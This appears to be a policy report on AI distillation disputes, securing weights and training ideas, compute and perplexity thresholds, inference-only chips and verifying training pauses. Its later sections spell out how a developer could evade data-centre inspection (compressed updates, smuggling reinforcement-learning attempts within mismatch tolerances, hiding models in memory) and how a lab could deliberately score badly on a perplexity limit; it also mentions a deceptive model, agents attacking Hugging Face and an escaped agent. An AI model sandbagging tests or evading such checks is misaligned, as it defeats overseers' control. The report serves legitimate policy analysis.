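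The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Anthropic had to switch it off for 18 days that month. Kimi K3 was available by 23 July, so Moonshot had a few weeks at most to use Fable's answers. Data collected in that time could improve a model late in its training, but it can't explain how Moonshot built the base model.

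The agencies call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. At $25 per million tokens, 150,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would have cost DeepSeek about $3,750. The criticism is right only in the sense that the quoted figure excludes the money American companies spent to build the models that produced those answers.

None of the accused firms has given a detailed public defence in the coverage of these accusations. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story Broadband Breakfast ran as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied for them the next day. It called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a "common practice" and said that American companies had themselves distilled many Chinese models, according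 to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also objected to security agencies intervening on behalf of private companies, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*.

The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, and the American agencies say so too. The agencies object to fake accounts and broken terms of use, which the ministry doesn't address when it defends distillation. An American company that trains on a Chinese open-weight model doesn't need fake accounts, because it can download the model.

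Two days after the warning, Anthropic published new accusations. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. In one instance, Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 requests from 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It believes Moonshot then trained on the answers. Moonshot declined to comment. If the accusations are true, Moonshot got a very good set of prompts, because real customers ask about things that a company's own prompt writers wouldn't think of. Moonshot would also have exposed its customers' data, including surveillance video from outside Chinese military sites, to an American company.

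A model distilled from another can surpass the original if its developer adds reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The score then comes from the task, so the original model's answers no longer set the limit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Broadband Breakfast, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." That would be true of a company that only copied other companies' models.

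### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

A rival can also save years of work by learning how a developer trains its models. In July 2026 RAND extended its work on weights to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal or leak these insights, in nine categories, and proposes five security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to protect against increasingly capable attackers.

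A model's weights are one very large file, while the ideas behind it are scattered across code, documents, chat messages, experiments and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass an idea on. Limits on outgoing data are one of the best defences for weights, but they do almost nothing to protect ideas. A 1,000-word description of a training method takes up about 6 kilobytes. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief could send it in 6 thousandths of a second, while a 1-terabyte file of weights would take 11.6 days. Even RAND's stricter limit for SL4, about 1.6 kilobytes per second for a model of that size, would delay the description by only about four seconds.

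RAND's main answer is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people know all of any important idea. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary company security and need-to-know rules. ISL3 adds formal classification, separate networks, and checks on suppliers and insiders. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government help and years of preparation.

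This would be hard to impose on AI researchers, who are used to discussing their work and changing employers. Employees who leave take what they know with them. Compartments can also hinder safety, because a researcher who sees only one part of the training process may not notice that two harmless-looking changes cause problems together. RAND leaves companies to decide which ideas are worth this much protection.

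An idea helps a rival less at first than a stolen model would, because the rival still needs chips, data and a training run. But the idea can be more useful later, because the rival can use it again for its next model, when stolen weights would be out of date. For example, if a method cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third, a company with a third of the leader's chips can use it to match the leader's model.

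### How quickly other developers catch up

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's Capabilities Index, four months of progress is just under 5 points, compared with the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

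Neither figure shows that a rival can do everything the leader could do four months earlier. A broad average can hide a much longer lag in one field, and developers can train specifically for well-known benchmarks. AISI's range avoids the first problem because it covers only cyber tasks, so it provides little evidence about biology. Performance on those tasks is also only partial evidence of how a model would perform against real networks, where staff may notice an attack and respond.

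A lag between public releases can also understate the leader's advantage, because developers use their best models internally before they sell them. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind American ones. That lag is longer than Epoch's figure, but Epoch compared open models with closed ones, so both could be right.

It isn't clear how much of the catching up is independent. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI make some of the best-known open-weight models, and the American agencies accuse all four of distillation. If American companies managed to block distillation, the lag might grow, or it might barely change if the researchers who credit Moonshot's own work are right.

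On these figures, perfect protection of a model's weights lasts only a few months before most people can download a similar model. For a terrorist group that could never train a frontier model, when that similar model is openly released may matter more than the security of any one American company. A state has more to gain from stealing the weights, because it could use the model in secret during those months and train a successor from a better starting point.

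### Controlling who can use a model

Access controls on users are the main defence against distillation, and they also reduce ordinary misuse. According to Toh and Jain, a developer that hosts a model can watch how people use it, limit their requests, investigate abuse, cut off accounts, update the safeguards or withdraw the model.

**Identity checks and usage limits.** A limit on each account does little if one customer can open thousands. The accounts Anthropic described in February averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might easily exceed. The 5,380 accounts in the September case averaged 56. A limit low enough to stop such accounts would drive away honest customers. Identity checks help by making each extra account more expensive. If a fake account costs $5, 24,000 of them cost $120,000, but at $100 each they cost $2.4 million, six times the assumed price of the answers.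 Anthropic has strengthened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types that fraudsters exploited most.

Monitoring can help detect attempts to copy a model's capabilities. One request for help with data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other warning signs, including accounts that are active around the clock and new subscriptions that immediately reach maximum use. The agencies also want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to share information, because a campaign spread over several services may look ordinary to each of them.

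Their most contentious advice, as Help Net Security reports it, is that a provider could respond to a suspected distiller by limiting the depth of the model's reasoning, varying its style, or quietly sending the customer to a weaker model. This would spoil the data without alerting the distiller, who might otherwise open new accounts. But an automated service for hospital patients also runs all night, and a provider could flag it by mistake. The hospital would then get worse answers and not know why. Secret downgrading needs a low error rate and some way for honest customers to find out and complain.

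**Staged access.** A developer can give a new ability to a few trusted users first and to others later, or never. Toh and Jain propose three permanent tiers. Models for learning would be open to everyone, models for research and business would require registration as they become more capable, and frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations, with full records of their use. Evaluators would judge each model on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, and the model would go in the highest tier that any one of these required. An independent body would make the decision, so a developer couldn't put its own model in a lower tier to win customers. But if open-weight models stay as close behind the frontier as they are now, a model in the top tier could have an open-weight equivalent within months.

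Anthropic already offers one model under two sets of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and as the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 for selected users. Because both rely on the same training, Anthropic can test the underlying abilities once, but it has to test each set of safeguards separately. The arrangement works only as well as the stricter safeguards do, as the workaround for the previous version of Fable showed in June.

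OpenAI similarly restricts GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities. Based on AISI's estimate of the lag, this might give defenders four to seven months to find and fix flaws before open models reach the same level.

Restrictions like these also limit what a rival can distil. When Fable refuses a request, a distiller gets no useful answer to train on, and the agencies' list of models that Moonshot used includes Fable 5 but not Mythos 5. The protection is incomplete because skills overlap. A student model that learns from Fable to find and repair faults in ordinary code also learns much of what it needs to exploit them.

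### Whether a distilled model is as safe as its teacher

Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the original. It doesn't report a test of this, but there are good reasons to expect it. Filters that run outside the teacher model don't pass to the student. A company collecting coding examples will probably discard refusals as useless, so the student won't learn which requests the teacher refuses. The extra training can also accidentally weaken the student's own safeguards, as in the fine-tuning experiments that Toh and Jain cite.

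Some caution could still carry over, because a student trained on enough of the teacher's warnings and polite refusals would learn to produce them. Much depends on what the student's developer wants. DeepSeek apparently used Claude to write acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which suggests that it was choosing the conduct it wanted rather than simply inheriting Claude's. A direct test would give the same dangerous requests to the teacher and to the student before and after distillation. The evidence will remain indirect until someone publishes that comparison for a range of models.

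This makes distillation different from theft. A thief gets a copy of a tested model, and most of the test results still apply until the thief modifies it. A distilled model has different weights, which come from the rival's own pretraining and a new round of post-training. It could match its teacher at programming and still behave differently when a task turns out to be impossible, or when it finds a password it wasn't meant to use. OpenAI's successive models differ in this way even though OpenAI controls their whole training.

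The student's behavior therefore has to be tested from scratch, which is hard for the teacher's developer to do. Anthropic would know which model a thief had stolen, but after distillation it has only a record of the questions and answers, as it did with MiniMax, and it can't test the student until the rival lets outsiders use it.

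## Whether a limit on training can be defined and enforced

A company is training whether it distils a rival's model, updates its own or pretrains a new one, but few people want the same rules for all three. Anyone who wants to limit training has to say which kinds the limit covers and be able to tell whether a data centre is doing them.

### Where the law draws the line

Existing laws mostly use compute thresholds. A developer can calculate the compute for a training run before it starts, and an inspector can roughly check the figure from the number of chips and the length of the run.

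| Law | Threshold | What it requires above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
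| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

None of these laws bans training or requires a developer to ask permission before starting. The European Commission has the strongest powers, since it can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, but the developer could still train the model and use it elsewhere.

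The hypothetical 1-trillion-parameter model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is 60% of the European threshold and 6% of the American ones. None of the duties in the table would apply to it automatically.

The European threshold also creates only a presumption of systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers that could affect a whole society. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it does.

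### When a modified copy counts as a new model

Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Those duties cover only the modification.

For the hypothetical model, a third is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train it on another 6.7 trillion tokens. Hardly anyone who adapts a model trains it that much. The distillation example in the previous section would use about 1/400 of that compute, and removing the model's safeguards would use about 1/67,000,000, so neither would count.

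If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines use a third of a general threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, that threshold is 10²³ FLOP, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. For the hypothetical model, a company that can't estimate the original compute would therefore face a limit 60 times lower than a company that can.

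The guidelines treat everything the original developer does to a model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model. Its updates therefore never create a new model in law, but the compute they use counts toward the model's total. If the developer used another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on updates, the model would reach the 10²⁵ threshold. SB 53 also counts the compute a developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both laws therefore cover repeated updates, which a rule on pretraining alone would miss.

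The one-third rule is a reasonable way to decide who has to complete the paperwork, because it exempts thousands of small firms that fine-tune models for their own use. However, it does not reliably show whether a copy still behaves like the tested model.

### Why compute is becoming a worse measure

Legislators chose compute because models trained with more of it have usually been more capable. This is still true on average, but developers now have several ways to get a more capable model from the same amount of training.

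Reinforcement learning can change a model greatly without a new pretraining run. After OpenAI's planned fix for GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, the corrected model and the deceptive one could have nearly the same total training compute. The Commission's guidelines count reinforcement learning towards the total, but a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add much more or much less ability than a FLOP of pretraining.

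*Beyond Training* (2026) describes heavier use of inference as a way around training thresholds, because a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can reach frontier-level results through long reasoning, repeated attempts or software that organises its work. If a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts, 100 attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one correct solution (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), which a computer can find if it can check the answers. Repeated attempts help much less when nobody can check the answers quickly. *Beyond Training* draws on earlier work to argue that regulators should count the compute used for both training and inference, but a developer can't know in advance how much compute its customers will use to run a model.

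Distillation lets a company benefit from a rival's compute without adding it to its own total. New York's legislature tried to address this in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. The act was later amended.

Better algorithms make any fixed compute threshold less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP takes 1.25 × 10²⁴ three years later, and a developer can build it while staying well below the European threshold. Lowering the threshold to compensate would cover more and more ordinary models from small companies. The Commission can change its threshold without a new law, and California's technology department has to recommend updates every year, but both would be adjusting to progress that has already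 happened.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different approach in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They would regulate the companies that do the most advanced AI research, whatever models those companies produce. The rules might apply to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

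Many of the dangers described in earlier sections are reasons to regulate companies by how much they spend rather than models by how much compute trained them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the model that most of them ran. A company can have a badly guarded server, a disloyal employee or an unsafe test environment regardless of how much compute went into a particular model. A spending threshold is also harder to avoid by rearranging training, since a company that splits one large run into several smaller ones spends just as much.

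But a spending threshold could miss a small company with an unusually efficient method, or a group that makes an open-weight model more dangerous at little cost. The threshold also identifies only who has to follow the rules. A government that wanted to slow or stop training would still have to say what a covered company may not do, which requires some measure of the training itself. SB 53 already combines the two approaches by applying its strictest duties to developers that pass both the compute threshold and $500 million in revenue.

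### Limiting prediction error

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models on this measure and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity is another way of expressing the prediction error in scaling laws. Suppose a model reads the phrase "strong black coffee" one word at a time, and predicts "strong" with a probability of 1/8, "black" with 1/4 and "coffee" with 1/2. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4.

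log-perplexity = −(ln 1/8 + ln 1/4 + ln 1/2) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.386

perplexity = e^1.386 = 4

On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as an even choice among four words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

OpenAI measures its base models on code from its internal codebase that it kept out of their training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that Pachocki connects with each level. The perplexities in the second column follow from his figures, assuming natural logarithms.

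| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A later model began solving open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | More transformative abilities, but OpenAI doesn't know which |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought. He thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could help produce advances in pretraining faster than safety research could keep up.

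A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute threshold. A developer that finds a more efficient training method can build a stronger model with the same compute, but the model's perplexity will be lower. Developers can also use scaling laws to forecast perplexity unusually well, so they would normally know before a large run whether the model would cross the limit.

The main weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own perplexity figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although OpenAI had developed reasoning models in the meantime. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges the problem, which is presumably why he also wants "other measurements", but those are the part of the plan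 that most needs details.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the less accurate of two models can have the lower, and so better, perplexity. As an extreme example, suppose one model gives the correct token a 99% chance nine times and a 0.01% chance the tenth time. Its log-perplexity is 0.93. Another model gives the correct token a 45% chance every time and a wrong one 55%, so its first choice is always wrong, but its log-perplexity is only 0.80. Real models trained on similar data rarely differ in this way, but a regulator still couldn't safely treat a small difference in perplexity as a difference in ability.

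Comparing companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's software splits 1,000 bytes of code into 250 tokens, and its model averages an error of 0.8 per token, for a total of 200. If another company's software splits the same code into 333 tokens, a model that predicts the whole passage equally well averages an error of 0.6 per token. It looks better only because its tokens are shorter. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests reporting the error per byte instead, which would be the same for both models. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokens, so he could report a comparable score of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

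A shared limit would also give a company close to it a reason to score badly on the test, whereas companies normally want to score well. The company could leave some kinds of text out of the training data or submit an earlier version of the model. Outsiders would have to choose the test text, keep it secret and watch the model being tested.

International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A company could therefore declare that it had reached the milestone when it wanted to continue. Developers don't yet have a limit they could agree to, though Pachocki has offered a useful measure and published data that OpenAI had good commercial reasons to keep secret.

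### Chips that can run models but not train them

A limit on training might be easier to enforce if chips couldn't do the prohibited training. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause, in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. The researchers include William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, both at the University of California, Berkeley. Holliday told Nautilus that the pause might last ten years.

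The chips would restrict operations that training needs and inference doesn't, chiefly the backward pass and the weight updates. Training also requires a chip to store many intermediate results until the backward pass is finished. A designer can leave out the circuits and memory that only training needs and use the space to speed up inference.

Holliday says the chips could also block any model that hasn't passed agreed safety standards. In the strictest design, the manufacturer would build the architecture and weights of one approved model into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but they don't sell well because a better model soon comes out. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the Berkeley economist Barry Eichengreen argue that a pause on new models would remove this drawback.

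However, if someone found a dangerous flaw in a model built into millions of chips, its developer couldn't fix the weights. The developer could add filters around the model, but a flaw that filters couldn't catch would remain until somebody replaced the hardware. A chip that loads only weights with a regulator's digital signature would allow repairs, but a thief who stole the signing key could approve their own model.

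The plan relies on the fact that few companies can make advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them, and ASML depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Fithian says China has come closest to building its own complete supply chain but is still well short. A handful of governments could therefore control the supply of new chips, at least for some years.

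Chips already in use are harder to deal with. The researchers propose that governments find and register the vast majority of them, check that they aren't training frontier models, and phase them out as inference-only chips become available. Fithian thinks tax and sales records would reveal most of them, since businesses that buy expensive equipment want to deduct the cost. This should work for ordinary companies but not for a government buying chips through smugglers. Some training chips could stay in internationally supervised "scientific preserves" for research that their users declare and inspectors can follow.

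The technology for inference-only chips, which can run AI models but not train them, isn't quite ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates their manufacture as moderately feasible, within one to four years. It warns that users could probably adapt some of today's inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. New chips would have to be designed to be bad at training, and to stay bad at it while skilled engineers spent years looking for ways around the design.

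Some training methods need no backward pass. Sadhika Malladi and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could fine-tune language models with forward passes alone, by changing the weights slightly in random directions and measuring whether the results improved. This is far too inefficient for pretraining a frontier model, but it might be good enough to change the behaviour of an existing one.

### Reinforcement learning on inference-only chips

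Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for the plan, because most of the compute can go to inference. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the best ones. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating it. If the model makes 100 attempts of equal length and the developer trains only on the best one, training takes 3 units of compute for every 100 used to generate the attempts, or about 3% of the total.

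An inference-only chip that could load any weights would therefore be very useful for reinforcement learning. A developer could generate attempts on a large, legal fleet of these chips, train on a few hidden chips, and load the updated weights back into the fleet. The fleet's inability to run backward passes would hardly slow the developer down.

A chip that runs only approved models would prevent this, because the first update turns the approved model into a different one. This restriction is therefore more important than the missing operations, at least for stopping further training of existing models. The missing operations matter more for pretraining, where the chips doing the work have to run the backward pass.

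Locked chips could still give a developer limited help in training a new model. The developer could have the approved model attempt millions of problems on them, keep the answers that passed an automatic check, and use its hidden chips to train a different model on those answers. As in distillation, the second model would learn from the approved model's output, and it might become somewhat better than the approved model at tasks that a computer can check. To keep improving, it would eventually need to learn from its own attempts, which the locked chips couldn't generate.

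### Checking what a data centre is doing

Until manufacturers had replaced the old chips, inspectors would need to confirm that data centres full of training chips were only running models, not training them, which is called inference verification.

Inspectors could limit how fast racks of servers send data, because chips exchange far more data in training than in inference. A copy that generates 100 tokens a second sends out about 400 bytes a second, so a rack limited to 100 kilobytes a second could still carry the output of about 250 copies. In training, the machines also have to send each other updates to the model's weights. A full update to 1 trillion weights at 16 bits each is 2 terabytes, which would take 231 days to send at that speed, and ordinary pretraining would need a great many such updates.

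The limit doesn't show what the servers are computing, so inspectors would also check a sample of their outputs. The operator would declare which model it was running. Devices on the cables would record the servers' inputs and outputs, and inspectors would run the sampled inputs through the declared model on machines they trusted. If the results matched the recorded outputs, the servers had probably been running that model.

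A determined developer might get around current versions of these checks. It could compress an update to about a hundredth of its size, which would cut 231 days to 2.3 days. It could also train on each rack separately and combine the results every few days, if one rack had enough memory to train the whole model.

Reinforcement learning would be easier to hide. The developer would generate attempts on the inspected servers and train on the best ones in a secret data centre with perhaps 5% of the developer's chips. It could divide the model into parts of about 3 gigabytes, each small enough to load through a 100-kilobyte-per-second connection in a little over eight hours. Rounding makes some outputs differ slightly even when the developer is honest, and existing prototypes tolerate mismatches in about 1% of outputs. That tolerance might be enough to smuggle out the best 1% of the attempts,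 which is roughly as many as the secret data centre could train on.

Any one of three stronger checks would probably make this impractical with current training methods.

- Inspectors could account for more than 95% of the servers' computing work or memory. The hidden work on the inspected servers would then be no larger than what the developer could do in its secret data centre.
- They could wipe the servers' memory every few minutes and reload only the declared model. In five minutes, a 100-kilobyte connection could load 30 megabytes, about a hundredth of one 3-gigabyte part.
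- They could make their comparison of outputs exact enough that less than 0.01% could escape notice. The developer could then recover only 1 attempt in 10,000. Reinforcement learning already starts to suffer when a developer discards more than about 15 attempts in 16.

When researchers worked out these levels, no known prototype had reached any of them, although memory checks and more exact comparisons looked achievable on fairly short notice. Wiping memory reliably is especially hard. In a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each, someone could hide a 1-gigabyte model in about 0.005% of the memory. Fithian told Nautilus that verification tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable.

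If inspectors had one of these checks ready early enough, it might delay forbidden training by a year or more while developers looked for new methods. That could be long enough to build security features into new chips. The delay would be much less certain if developers already had AI that could invent training methods quickly.

### Hidden and distributed training

Fithian is more optimistic than this suggests because he thinks a violation would have to be enormous to matter. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. A country would struggle to take that many chips out of normal use without anyone noticing.

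His argument is strong for a new frontier pretraining run, but the computing power needed to violate a limit depends on the kind of training. MIRI's draft treaty caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP, which a thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could reach in about three days. Someone could therefore break that rule without taking over one of the world's largest data centres.

This explains why the treaty would have inspectors monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At the same efficiency, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for a whole training run, so one small cluster is not much of a threat. But if a developer could link 100 of them over the internet without losing efficiency, the clusters would reach the limit in 18 days, or in 36 days at half the efficiency.

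Research on distributed training is making a limit easier to evade. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish more efficient methods, and warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait. It adds that smuggling and legal sales are increasing the number of chips in smaller countries, and concludes that nobody knows how much more hardware could spread before a limit became unenforceable. Registering chips now would preserve the option of a limit at fairly low cost, even for a government that doesn't want one yet.

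Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge that violations could also get easier to hide as training methods improve. If the compute needed to train a model of Astra's ability halves every year, a run that took 100,000 chips would take about 3,100 after five years and about 100 after ten. If it halves every two years, the run would still take about 3,100 chips after ten. Whether the limit can be enforced for the working paper's full ten-year term therefore depends heavily on how much a pause slows research into training methods.

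Growing computing power also gives inspectors less time to react. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. If both keep buying chips during the pause, either could advance faster if it later broke the agreement. A secret advance that would have taken a year at the start would take three months with four times as many chips. A hardwired pause would largely avoid this, because most of the new chips couldn't train a frontier model.

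### What the United States and China have agreed

A ten-year pause would need both countries to take part. Holliday says the working paper covers only the case in which each country wants to pause if it can be confident that the other has. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday add that governments should see themselves as playing a repeated game, in which a country that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation for years. The prospect of that loss deters cheating less if cheating once could produce a system powerful enough to win outright. A country that expected this would have little reason to care about later rounds, so inspectors would have to discover cheating before it produced such a system.

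So far the two governments have agreed on much less. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, which commits nobody to a limit, and their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The incident channel and regular dialogue that followed Xi's state visit in September 2026 could help the countries warn each other about an escaped agent. Neither arrangement lets one country count the other's chips or inspect its data centres.

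Without an agreement, the United States could still pause or slow down on its own. Holliday thinks a temporary American pause might encourage China to take an interest in one. However, *Agreements Have a Clock* suggests that some domestic pacing rules could make the world less safe. In a version of its mathematical model where the country in second place keeps racing, these rules reduce the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but increase the overall chance of one. One such rule is a delay before developers use new models for AI research, much like the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out. The result depends on untested assumptions about how a rival would respond.

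## How limits on copying and limits on training affect each other

Anthropic announced two limits on itself on 30 November 2026, the 14-day wait and a delay of its next pretraining run. It linked the delay to the security of its weights.

### Security as a condition of training

Anthropic delayed the start of the run by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than the company had at the time. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

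It makes sense to improve security before training rather than before release, because a thief could steal the weights as early as the first weeks of a run. With enough chips, the thief could then finish training the model. If a developer builds its defences during the run, somebody may copy the weights before the defences are ready.

Amodei wants to write something similar into law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that accuses him of seeking rules that suit his own company, adds that testers would try to breach the protections on model weights and secret training methods. The government could block training as well as release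 if it found the risk unacceptable.

A strict enough security requirement would in effect halt frontier training. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, and the SL5 Task Force is aiming for SL5 defences in 2028 or 2029. If a law allowed frontier training only behind such defences, probably nobody could legally start a run for about two years.

Anthropic's own delay is much narrower. The company held back the full internal use of one frontier model, and it paused the general release of new ones until it gets better at detecting misuse. Much of its other work continued. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It had also finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

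Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. But the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect the weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished a batch of models and would have spent the autumn on post-training anyway. That is a fair question, given the three recently completed models, but only someone with access to Anthropic's schedule could answer it.

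Another criticism of Anthropic's delay is that rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google had probably trained most of them before the delay began, so the releases don't show that it gained anything from the delay. However, they show that one company can improve its own security by delaying without slowing the field.

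### Copies as a research workforce

A halt on pretraining would leave existing models running, and those models can do AI research. Anthropic says it was running about 30,000 agents at once in August 2026. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research that month, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so they need outside confirmation.

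A halt to training could even increase the number of AI copies running, because chips that no longer train a new model can run copies of an old one. The cluster in the worked example could run about 77,000 copies.

AI research wouldn't speed up in proportion to the number of copies working on it, because it also needs computing power for experiments, as Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. As a simple illustration, suppose the pace of research is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power for experiments. Doubling the number of copies would then increase the pace by only 41%, unless the computing power for experiments doubled as well, in which case the pace would double. A halt on pretraining could free chips for running both copies and experiments, although researchers wouldn't be able to test their ideas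 in a full-sized pretraining run.

The best outside evidence on the size of the effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

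METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of twice.

The estimate depends a good deal on METR's choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's own cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic employees claimed in informal polls that the latest internal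 model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

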